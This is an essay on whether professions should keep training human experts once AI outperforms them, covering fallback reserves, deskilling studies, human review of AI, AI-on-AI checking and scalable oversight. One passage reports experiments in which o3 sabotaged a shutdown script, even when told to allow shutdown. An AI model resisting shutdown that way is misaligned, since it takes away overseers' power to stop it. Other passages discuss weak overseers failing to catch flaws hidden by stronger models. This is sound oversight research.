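Suppose an AI completes 90 of 100 tasks each day, while a worker alone completes 60 if she has kept in practice and 50 if she hasn't. If the AI is down on 5% of days, her practice adds an average of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 completed tasks a day. If next year's AI completes 99 tasks, her practice still adds 0.5, because her skill counts only on days when the AI is down. If next year's AI is instead down on only 1% of days, her practice adds 0.1. An expert's value as a fallback therefore depends on how often the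 AI is down, regardless of how far it has overtaken her.

A more reliable AI also makes skill harder to keep, because the worker gets fewer chances to practice alone. In the model, her skill declines unless her involvement exceeds γ / (φπ + γ), where γ is the rate at which unused skill erodes, φ is the rate at which she learns, and π is the rate at which the AI fails. In an illustration by Singh and colleagues with γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, she needs an involvement of 57% to keep her skill steady if the AI fails 45% of the time, and 92% if it fails 5% of the time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 article *Ironies of automation*.

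The firm in the model picks a level of skill that is good enough for emergencies, brings the least skilled workers up toward it and lets the most skilled ones decline. This pattern can reverse when workers are free to change jobs. In the same illustration, the target is about 0.25, half of what the AI achieves. It falls to about 0.08 if the firm expects the AI to fail 30% of the time instead of 35%, and to zero if it expects failures less than about 10% of the time.

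These failure rates are far higher than a hospital would accept, and the exact figures mean little. But they show that a firm can sensibly give up its reserve while failures are still fairly common, if it would lose only the revenue from unfinished tasks. A hospital must count the patients a failure would harm as well. The model also assumes that the worker can do the same job as the AI, only less well. If AI lets a hospital treat three times as many patients, or attempt treatments that no doctor could manage alone, skilled doctors can restore only the older, smaller service when it fails.

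### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

In Singh and colleagues' model, the worker's skill adds nothing to production while the AI works. But people who check work for errors can catch some of what an automated checker misses. Gan and Gan modeled this case and found that a better automated checker can lead an organization to keep less human skill.

They measure the ability to tell bad work from good with the *sensitivity index*, written *d*′. It is zero for someone who can't tell them apart, and it rises as the person catches more errors or raises fewer false alarms. The model adds up the squares of the index from each source:

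*d*′² = baseline + human skill + automated checker

The baseline of 0.25 represents what people would notice without special training. If they wrongly flag 5% of good work, they catch about 13% of errors alone. A weak checker worth 2.25 raises that to 47%, and one added unit of human skill raises it to 59%. With a strong checker worth 16, they catch 99.1%, and the same added skill raises that only to 99.4%. The training costs the same in both cases, so an organization with the strong checker buys less of it. Existing skill then erodes by 15% per period in the simulation until it settles at a lower level.

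Gan and Gan simulated organizations that differed only in the quality of their checkers. Each organization had used its checker for a long time before the checker failed.

| Automated checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | After 5 periods without it | After 10 periods without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
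| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These percentages come from a model with invented parameters, and nobody has measured them in a real organization. The simulated checker is down a fifth of the time, which is a lot. Recovery is also quick, because new training starts to help in the next period. A profession with a ten-year training lag would stay near the low figure for much longer.

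The organizations in the table plan ahead and bear the full cost of every error they miss. If an organization with the medium checker bore only 30% of that cost, it would keep even less skill, and when the checker failed it would catch 23% of errors instead of 50%.

The simulation also gives a good reason to want the strong checker. Over a long run of good and bad periods, the organization with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weak checker misses 15.0%. The organization with the strong checker has less skilled people, but it does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3% of errors against 23.0%. It has made the right choice if an error does the same harm whenever it happens and errors are no more common during interruptions.

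The case for a reserve is therefore strongest where checker failures and errors coincide. A software change may disable the checker and introduce new bugs at the same time, and an attacker may wait for the checker to go down. A regulator may also refuse to accept very poor protection on any day, however good the average is. Gan and Gan calculated that requiring an organization to catch at least half of all errors whenever its checker is down adds nothing to total costs with the weak or medium checker, but raises them by about 15% with the strong one, from 0.701 to 0.807 in the model's units. That is still well below the total of 1.203 with the medium checker, so it would be better to buy the best AI and pay people to practice than to use a worse AI that keeps them in practice.

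Average uptime is a poor guide to readiness, because an AI that is down 1% of the time may be down for 14 minutes a day or for three and a half days once a year. Gan and Gan compared scattered interruptions with long ones, each totaling 20% of the time. With scattered interruptions, the first unit of skill was always worth 2.46 to the organization. With long ones, it was worth 4.38 during an interruption but only 1.98 while the checker was working. Long interruptions therefore make skill most valuable once they have begun, but give the organization less reason to prepare beforehand.

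The result depends on people and checkers being substitutes. Some tools make an expert's interpretation more valuable, and an organization that adopted one would have a reason to train its people more.

### Whether doctors lose skill

The best-known evidence that professionals get worse after they start using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths on the screen. The doctors then used it on some days and not on others. In the three months before they had the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the next three months, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it.

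Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviewed the study for American specialists. The study covers 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 doctors, each of whom had already done more than 2,000. The 6-point drop is statistically significant, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the study is observational, and the patients before and after the AI arrived may have differed in unrecorded ways. It also omits how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas found hardly changed, and the doctors found 8 cancers afterwards, compared with 6 before.

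The share of men among the patients rose from 38% to 45%. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so this change alone should have raised detection slightly, which makes the drop harder to attribute to differences between the patients.

The doctors may have looked less carefully. They had an average of 28 years' experience, so it seems unlikely that they forgot how to recognize an adenoma in three months. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, suggested that doctors may put less effort into their own decisions once they have AI. Zhou mentions an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping them. If attention is the problem, doctors might recover within days of losing the AI, whereas lost skill would take far longer to rebuild.

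A Norwegian trial fits the idea that the effect is temporary. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across. Experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after losing it. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group was significantly worse at the end than at the start. Six doctors did worse, five did better and two stayed about the same.

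Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors no longer had AI in the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. But their trial can't rule out a modest loss. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and the improvement beginners normally make over two years could hide a decline. The experienced doctors got no benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also found no decline in unaided detection in a three-year Japanese study of 4,712 patients, but those doctors had time to improve too. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the Polish result as a signal that needs testing, which seems right.

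Even if the Polish figure is correct, it's a weak reason to do without AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which AI raised detection by 8 points, from 36.7% to 44.7%. If using AI makes doctors 6 points worse when they work without it, patients are still better off with AI on average unless it is unavailable for more than 8 / (8 + 6) = 57% of colonoscopies. The comparison is rough because the numbers come from different clinics. In a trial at Zhou's own hospital, AI brought no clear gain that could offset a loss of skill.

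### What pilots and reactor operators have to do

Airlines have relied on automation for much longer than hospitals have. Gan and Gan summarize several studies of its effects on pilots. In simulator tests, pilots who relied on automation kept more of their skill at handling the controls than of the thinking skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of where the plane is. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience was. Like the colonoscopy study, most of this research is observational.

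The finding about recent practice counts against plans to stop training and rely on existing senior experts in an emergency. A surgeon with thirty years' experience who has spent the last eight watching a robot operate may be a poor substitute for it. She would probably relearn much faster than a beginner would learn, but that doesn't help a patient who needs surgery immediately.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, citing an increase in handling errors. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days, either in the same type of plane or in an approved simulator. A pilot who falls short must make three more under the supervision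 of a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. The rule doesn't set how much of each flight a pilot must fly by hand.

The rules for nuclear reactors are much stricter. To keep an active license, operators must work shifts totaling at least 56 or 60 hours a quarter, about 11% of a full-time job. Under American federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, an operator who misses the minimum must work 40 hours under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before returning to duty. Every operator must also pass an operating test each year. At research reactors and others that don't generate power, the minimum working time is only four hours a quarter.

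Medicine could adopt this system using a modest amount of experts' time. If each expert in a reserve of 145 spent 11% of their working time without AI, the practice would take up the time of about 16 full-time experts. It needn't put patients at risk either. A radiologist can record her opinion of a scan before she sees the AI's, and the hospital can then follow whichever of the two has been more accurate on that kind of scan. She also finds out immediately where they disagree, which is more feedback than many radiologists get today.

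The rules count hours and takeoffs because these are easy to count, but a hospital needs to know how many errors its staff would catch without AI. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors among sound cases and testing people with and without their AI. In a test with only 100 planted errors, a team that really catches 50% of errors could easily score from about 40% to 60%, so a hospital would need larger tests, or results pooled over several years, to notice a gradual decline.

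### Whether something else could do the job

If an AI becomes unavailable because of an outage or a dispute with its supplier, the obvious backup is another AI. Suppose a hospital has two systems and each is down 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as a cloud provider that both systems use, that rises to about nine and a half hours. The hospital could reduce the shared risk by keeping an older model on its own computers. Once AI is far ahead of human experts, even the older model may be better than they are. This is probably the best objection to keeping human experts as a fallback, since they would then be needed only for the few failures that take out every system at once.

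A second AI is much less useful when the first one faces an unfamiliar case, because two models that learned from much the same material are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A new disease, for example, is missing from the training of both models, but also from the experience of every doctor. Gan and Gan warn that a human reviewer and a second model can share an error if both rely on the same faulty reference. People therefore have to be good at unfamiliar cases, not just think differently from AI, and a test on ordinary cases won't show whether they are. Someone also has to notice that the AI is failing while it still seems to work normally, which is a problem of oversight.

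Organizations can also stop work until the AI comes back. A law firm can postpone a routine contract for a week, and a clinic can reschedule most screening colonoscopies, but an emergency room can't postpone emergency care. Even stopping can take skill. At Three Mile Island, the reactor shut itself down within seconds, but the fuel kept producing heat, which caused the damage afterwards.

People who have lost their AI can also flag more cases as possible errors. In Gan and Gan's simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% lets the organization that had the strong checker catch 50.6% of errors when the checker first fails, up from 21.5%. If 10 of its 1,000 cases contain errors, it will catch about 5 of them instead of 2, but it will also raise 198 false alarms instead of about 50. If the organization can hold the flagged cases until the AI returns, this prevents harm with little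 extra work. If somebody has to investigate each one immediately, it will need more experts when it already has too few.

### How large a reserve

A promise to train people once the AI fails can't protect anyone until the training is finished. Gan and Gan turn this into a simple formula. Let *q* be the share of skill that survives each period, and *L* the number of periods before new training starts to help. If nobody is already in training, an organization that must stay above a required level the whole time needs, on the day the AI fails:

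starting stock = required level / *q*^(*L* − 1)

Suppose the required skill level is 1, 90% of skill survives each period, and new training takes four periods to help. If an organization starts at 1, its skill falls to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training helps. It needs to start at 1 / 0.9³ = 1.372, which falls to 1.235, 1.111 and then 1. The exponent is 3 because the organization has to get through the present period and three more.

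If the AI will be back before new experts can be trained, the reserve of human experts has to last only until then. In an outage of a few days, the number of competent people who can start work immediately matters far more than how long it takes to train others. The reserve can be smaller because people who return to the work during the outage will regain some skill, and smaller still if people already in training will qualify in time.

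Suppose the profession in the earlier example, which had 1,000 seniors before AI took over most of its work, loses its AI for a few weeks. If 30% of its cases can't wait, experts can work 50% more than normal for that long, and lack of practice makes them a quarter slower, the profession needs 300 / (1.5 × 0.75), or about 267 experts. Accountability seemed to require 145 to 345. The same people could do both jobs, since those who write the AI's rules and check its work are the natural ones to call when it fails. A fallback might therefore add about 120 people to the lower estimate and nobody to the higher one.

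The number of experts needed in reserve for outages depends mostly on how much of the work is urgent. The profession would need no reserve if every case could wait, or if a second AI could handle the urgent ones. If no case could wait, the same calculation gives 889 experts, nearly as many as before AI.

The AI might also become unavailable for years, for instance if a government banned it after a scandal or a foreign supplier left the market for good. Experts can't work overtime for a decade, but they would recover their speed with practice, so 300 could handle the urgent cases. If 5% of them leave each year, training takes ten years and nobody is in training when the AI disappears, the profession needs 300 / 0.95⁹ = 476 experts at the start. If 15 newly trained experts already join it each year, 300 are enough. Keeping about 150 people in training thus removes the need for 176 extra seniors.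 Without trainees, the number of seniors would also fall while the AI was still working, and the profession would have to rebuild from nothing.

If AI failed, an intake of 15 a year, down from 50 before AI, would provide only enough people for the urgent work. The other 70% of cases would have to wait at least ten years while the profession trained more people. Whether that risk justifies a larger intake depends on how likely AI is to be unavailable for that long. Few people would keep training as many experts as before just to guard against the permanent loss of AI, but a country that buys all its medical AI from abroad has more reason to do so than one that runs its own.

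A hospital can replace the guesses in this calculation with its own figures by switching off the AI for a day, keeping it on standby in case of trouble, and recording which cases could have waited and how long the others took. A law firm would probably find that a second AI or a short extension from the court would be enough for almost all of its work. The need for a fallback is therefore a reason for the firm to hire a few graduates next autumn, while the hospital may need a good share of its usual intake of trainees.

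## Whether people can oversee systems that know more than they do

Keeping experts in reserve helps only if somebody notices when an AI makes mistakes while seeming to work normally. The oversight argument for training experts is that noticing such mistakes requires people who know the field.

Oversight matters most when AI makes better decisions than people can, but that is also when people are least able to judge those decisions. A senior radiologist can easily correct an AI that reads scans like a second-year resident. But suppose the AI misreads 1% of scans and she misreads 5%. If they never misread the same scan, they will disagree about 60 of every 1,000 scans, and she will be wrong about 50 of those.

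### Correctness, aims and the power to stop

Suppose a hospital lets an AI choose which heart patients to operate on, and tells it to minimize deaths within 30 days of surgery. A statistician who knows little cardiology can check whether the AI's risk estimates are correct by comparing them with the hospital's death records.

Checking whether the AI serves the right aim is harder. It could reduce 30-day deaths by turning away the sickest patients, who may have the most to gain from surgery, and the statistician's figures for the patients it accepted would look excellent. Patients and the public can say what the hospital should aim for without any training, but only someone who knows heart surgery would probably suspect that the AI is turning the wrong people away.

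Nobody needs to know cardiology to stop the AI if its off switch works, and making the switch work is a job for engineers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes 2025 experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. A cardiologist can't fix that problem but could help decide when to stop the system, because patients may also die while it is off.

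### What happens when people review better machines

The usual safeguard is to let a person approve or change what an AI recommends. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered its results by 0.54 standard deviations.

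One research team tested people and AI, separately and together, on two tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%, so the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI, while people who are worse at it don't. If so, experts could quickly become less useful as reviewers once AI surpasses them.

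Those AI systems are old, so trials with doctors and newer models are more informative. In the best-known early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 made almost no difference, and GPT-4 alone did far better than the doctors. The trial did not test why, as Sánchez points out. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve on this result by customizing GPT-4 for collaboration. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on difficult kidney cases, and *RareLens* (2026) tested a system for managing rare diseases from start to finish.

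| Task and AI | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General diagnosis, GPT-4 (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| General diagnosis, customized GPT-4 (2026) | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on the workflow | 90% |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 (2026) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Rare diseases, RareLens (2026) | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

The doctors in the later studies gained a good deal from AI, so the most discouraging result of 2024 seems out of date. But in all four studies, the AI alone did better than doctors using it.

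In the kidney trial, doctors first answered wrongly in 178 cases where GPT-5 was right, and they corrected themselves in only 85. A wrong suggestion from the AI led a doctor to abandon a right answer just once. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a similar finding, described by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, from a study of 227 radiologists. The AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, yet its help did not improve their performance on average because they gave its output too little weight. These doctors lost more by ignoring the AI than by following it blindly, the mistake people often worry about.

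A little algebra shows why reviewing gets harder as AI improves. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that a reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that she spoils. She improves the results only if

(1 − *a*) *c* > *a f*

Suppose an expert who checks an AI's answers changes 2% of the right ones to wrong ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, she has to correct more than 18% of its mistakes to improve the results. If it is right 99% of the time, she makes the results worse even if she corrects every mistake. But if each of the AI's mistakes does ten times as much harm as one of hers, correcting 20% of them is enough to reduce the total harm, even at that accuracy.

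A hospital can also change what it asks the reviewer to do. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 generalist physicians cases based on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better treatment plans than they did without AI, but still scored below many AI systems alone. On average, they exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it, and they left out many of its good recommendations. If they had added everything it recommended to their plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4 alone.

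The doctors therefore knew useful things that the AI had missed. More than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors in the study were omissions, so it may make sense to let doctors add to an AI's plan freely but ask them for a reason before they remove anything. Rajpurkar proposes another division of labor, in which AI reads the scans it is confident about and doctors read the rest. Both ideas need tests on real patients, and the benefit will shrink if AI learns to include what doctors now add.

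The written cases in these studies leave out much of the mess of a real clinic. A 2026 review cited by Bentegeac and colleagues found that language models beat people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic. The trials also used AI that was trying to find the right diagnosis. They measured whether doctors improve the average answer, and can't show whether doctors would notice an AI pursuing the wrong aim.

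### When checking is easier than doing

People can sometimes check work they could never have done. For example, if an AI finds a solution to a 3-SAT puzzle with a thousand conditions, a clerk can check each condition in an afternoon. If the AI reports that no solution exists, nobody knows an equally short check that always works. Similarly, a radiologist can often take just seconds to confirm a tumor that an AI points out, but has to read the whole scan to confirm that it is clean.

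Mathematicians can get around this by writing the proof in a formal language and letting a program check each step. OpenAI and Anthropic did this with Lean, the most widely used of these programs, when their models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. No one has to follow the argument to know that every step is valid. The page for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is labeled "Human understanding: some parts".

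Lean can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) gives an example. The theorem that Lean checked for OpenAI has a slightly slower algorithm than the one in OpenAI's paper. The theorem still refutes the hypothesis, but a reader who saw only that the check succeeded would not have known about the difference. Both Lean proofs also measured time on a theoretical machine, and an independent researcher, Carlos Toledo, later reported checks that connect them to ordinary computers. He wrote that whether the formal definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem".

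That reading takes expertise, but far less work than the proof. Anthropic has also produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to about 13 million lines of Lean. The theorem can be stated in one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A mathematician can check in minutes that the formal statement matches this, and leave the computer to check the 13 million lines of proof.

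Someone also has to maintain the checker. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes how flaws in Lean had let it accept that an empty piece of text equals a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's theorem. Lean's developers merged a fix for one flaw, a memory problem, about three hours after the report and removed the remaining flaw within five days. They could do this because they understood the program in detail.

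Experts are still needed to work out what a result means. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis or a stronger one, and someone has to decide which parts of each still hold. Researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days, Lance Fortnow reported, and these make that work easier. In *The Purpose of Proofs*, Fortnow asks whether anyone would be satisfied with a Lean proof that P ≠ NP if they couldn't understand it. Someone who only needs to know whether the result is true probably would be, but a researcher who wants to build on it also needs to understand the proof.

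Formal proofs are also spreading to software. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, had taken 20 person-years. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

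This rules out a class of security flaws, but a payroll program could satisfy the same property and still pay everyone twice. To rule that out too, someone has to formally define correct pay, including overtime, sick leave and each state's tax rules. The definition could become nearly as long as the program, and writing it would take someone who knows payroll. Machine checking therefore reduces the need for people who can find errors in code much more than the need for people who know what the code is for.

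### Work that nobody can check in time

An adviser's recommendation to enter the Brazilian market has no formal proof, and its results may not be clear for five years. A doctor who advises a 50-year-old man to leave a slow-growing prostate cancer alone may wait fifteen. Catalini and colleagues describe the cost of checking such work with a simple formula:

cost of checking = *w t* / *S*

Here *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the time until the outcome is known and *S* is the expert's experience. All else equal, checking advice costs about 260 times as much when the result takes five years to arrive as when it takes a week. Most of that cost is for accepting responsibility until the result is known, since the expert doesn't work for all five years.

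If this cost is more than a firm will spend, but AI does the work cheaply, the three economists expect the firm to use the AI without checking its work. The danger is that an AI can give advice that looks good on every short-term measure. They give the example of a tutoring AI that keeps students happy by handing them the answers.

Firms and institutions also skip checks that take little effort. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, cites an examination of 300 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. At least 50 contained invented citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. Checking references takes no more expertise here than in *Ayinde*, so more experts would not have solved the problem unless somebody also gave them time and a reason to look. Cao notes that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because courts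 punish those who don't.

In fields where results take years to appear, an expert can still check the facts behind a recommendation, ask what would have to be true for it to work, and compare it with similar past decisions. Senior experts' judgment seems most useful for oversight in these fields. But these experts have also had to wait years for feedback on their own advice, so it is hard to know how good their judgment is. By contrast, a hospital that has replaced its doctors with AI for ordinary pneumonia can at least count how many patients recovered.

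### The Missing Junior Loop

If people need experience to check AI, and AI does the work that used to provide it, there will be fewer competent checkers just as there is more to check. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". In slightly simplified letters, their equation for how a society's stock of experience *S* changes over time is

change in *S* = *k E*^γ (*W* + σ*P*)^(1 − γ) − *dS*

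*E* is time spent studying, *W* is real work and *P* is simulated practice. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how realistic the practice is; γ is the importance of theory; *k* is a constant; and *d* is the rate at which experience fades or becomes outdated.

Because the equation multiplies study by practice, no amount of study helps someone who never practices. Suppose theory and practice matter equally, so γ is 0.5, and AI takes over three quarters of the real work. New experience then builds up half as fast, since the square root of a quarter is a half, and in the long run the stock of experience also halves. Simulation can make up the loss, but if it is half as useful as real work, each lost hour takes two hours of simulation to replace. Somebody would also have to pay for the simulation, whereas juniors used to earn a salary while they learned.

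The economists add a second problem, the "Codifier's Curse". Each time an expert corrects an AI, she creates data that developers can use to train its successor. An expert who refuses gains little, because a competitor will take the job. Overseeing AI can therefore remove the need for human oversight. This would be welcome if the AI learned what the expert knows, but harmful if it learned only to avoid her corrections.

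This is a theoretical model, and nobody has measured its parameters. It also assumes that people have to do a job, or simulate it, to be able to judge it. That isn't true of every job. Most soccer referees never played professionally, yet they judge players much more skilled than themselves. But fouls are visible, and the rules define them. A partner who reviews a merger agreement has to notice when a clause is missing, and it is hard to see how she would learn to do that without having worked on many agreements.

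Training people on simulators may also help less than it seems. Catalini and colleagues point out that AI can learn to do any task people can simulate perfectly. Trainees can learn what experts already know from simulators, but the unusual cases where oversight matters most are the hardest to simulate.

### Letting AI check AI

A second AI could do the checking instead, but like a backup AI, it may share the first one's blind spots. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence. Suppose an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and a second AI catches 90% of its mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, 0.2% of cases remain wrong. If half of the first AI's mistakes fall in blind spots they share, and the second AI misses all of those, 1.1% remain wrong, more than five times as many. The hospital would also record half as many corrections, which could easily be mistaken for fewer errors.

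The economists simply assume that AI systems share many of their errors, but how many they share is an empirical question. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu and colleagues found that teams combining models from different companies gave safer medical advice than teams in which one company's models reviewed their own work. Adding a reviewer didn't always help, and the gains depended on having a strong model do the final review. So a second AI can catch mistakes, especially if another company built it, but its errors are only partly independent of the first AI's.

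Supporters of AI-assisted oversight want AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone, as two opposing lawyers help a jury. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the judges could not read. Two AI models that had read the story argued for different answers. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

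The judges did not need to know more than the debaters, but they could rely on some facts because they saw quotations that a computer had confirmed came from the story. A dispute about whether to enter the Brazilian market may not include any facts confirmed in this way.

The size of the gap in ability also matters. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in several games. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player 400 points ahead should win about 10 games in 11. They estimated how well a chain of overseers would do if each one checked a somewhat stronger model and the final model was 400 points above the first overseer. The estimated success rate was 51.7% in debates, 13.5% in a game about finding hidden impostors and 10.0% in finding flaws that a model had hidden in computer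 code. Success rates were lower when the gap was larger.

These were games between AI models, and a real overseer can take more time, consult records and refuse to act until she is satisfied. Still, the results suggest that an expert's advantage over other people could stop mattering. If an AI were 1,000 points ahead of an expert and 1,500 ahead of a layperson, the chess formula implies that the expert would win about 1 contest in 300 and the layperson about 1 in 5,600. Neither could oversee the AI by outthinking it, so both would have to rely on things that are easier to check than to do. The expert would be preferable mainly because she knows where to find them.

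### Who can contest the advice

Some people want human experts more as a check on power than as a way to improve accuracy. In 2045, AI systems from two companies could draft a banking law for a parliament, assess its effects and advise every member on it. If no one else understood banking, members who suspected that the law favored the two companies could only ask those companies' systems.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that governments, companies and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and audiences. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions may slowly stop responding to what people want, even if no AI tries to seize power. Cao relates the argument to skill, saying that if a society stops rewarding long human learning today, fewer people will be able to govern more advanced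 AI later.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied on the forum LessWrong that he doubted people would lose control in this way if developers could make each AI do what its user intends at little extra cost. In that case, the members of parliament could have their own AI look for clauses that favor the two companies, and it would probably do so better than any human economist.

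Most people have always depended on experts they couldn't check. A patient in 1990 couldn't tell for herself whether her surgeon was right, but she could get a second opinion, and medical boards and courts could deal with bad surgeons. AI advice could have similar protections if there are many independent systems, public records of each one's performance, and laws that let people challenge decisions.

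Greenblatt's objection is strong, but it depends on having AI that reliably serves its user, and someone has to establish that it does. If the only evidence comes from the company that sells the system, parliament still has no independent way to check it. Human experts have an advantage even if they aren't smarter than AI, because they are separate people and some of them can disagree, resign or talk to a newspaper, whereas thousands of copies of one model may all give the same answer.

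But a country could train excellent economists and ignore them, and experts have interests of their own. The argument therefore supports keeping a modest number of independent experts in fields such as banking, public health, defense and AI itself, with access to the systems and the right to publish what they find. It is a much weaker reason to train large numbers of practitioners, such as another thousand radiologists.

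### Which expertise keeps its value

Once AI is reliably better than a senior expert, her second opinion on every ordinary case loses most of its value for oversight. So do the skills she uses mainly to produce answers, such as recalling precedents or recognizing pneumonia quickly. If she overrules the AI out of general unease, she will usually be wrong.

A doctor is still useful when she has information the AI lacks, for example because she has spoken to the patient's family. She can also notice when a target such as deaths within 30 days leaves out something patients care about. For this she needs broad experience of whole cases more than the highest accuracy on any single task.

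Another skill that will remain useful is finding out what really happened. A doctor who errs in 5% of cases can't grade an AI that errs in 1% by comparing its answers with her own. She has to use biopsies, later scans, autopsies and interviews with patients, and know which of them to trust. In software and mathematics, the corresponding skill is specifying exactly what a program should do or a theorem should state.

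This kind of audit needs few people. Measuring an error rate of about 1% to within a quarter of a percentage point takes around 6,000 cases, whether the AI treats 100,000 patients or 100 million. If each case takes ten minutes, that is about 1,000 hours, or seven months of one expert's work. A country that wanted separate figures for 100 kinds of case would need about 60 full-time experts. Gathering evidence of outcomes could take much longer than ten minutes per case, but even ten times as many experts would be a small share of most medical specialties. Many of them could also write the AI's rules and investigate harm.

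Their training would have to differ from today's. Wu, writing about radiology, warns of "never-skilling", in which trainees who use AI from the start never develop some abilities. She wants them to study cases the AI got wrong and to learn which patients and images its developers tested it on. A hospital could go further and have trainees follow some patients for years to see whether the AI's advice, and their own, turned out well.

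## How the answer depends on AI timelines

Even if AI overtakes a profession soon, people will still have to write the AI's rules, audit its work and cover for it in emergencies, so the profession has reasons to keep training a minority of its usual intake. Whether to train more people than that depends on when AI will overtake the profession, and forecasters disagree about that by decades.

### What the forecasts predict

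In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, so a forecast should spread its probability over many years. Even people known for short timelines do this. Ord cites, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon speeds up its own development. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. He thought 2028 was the most likely single year, but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

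Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. AI could surpass every lawyer without meeting either condition, so someone who shares Ord's views might expect that well before 2038.

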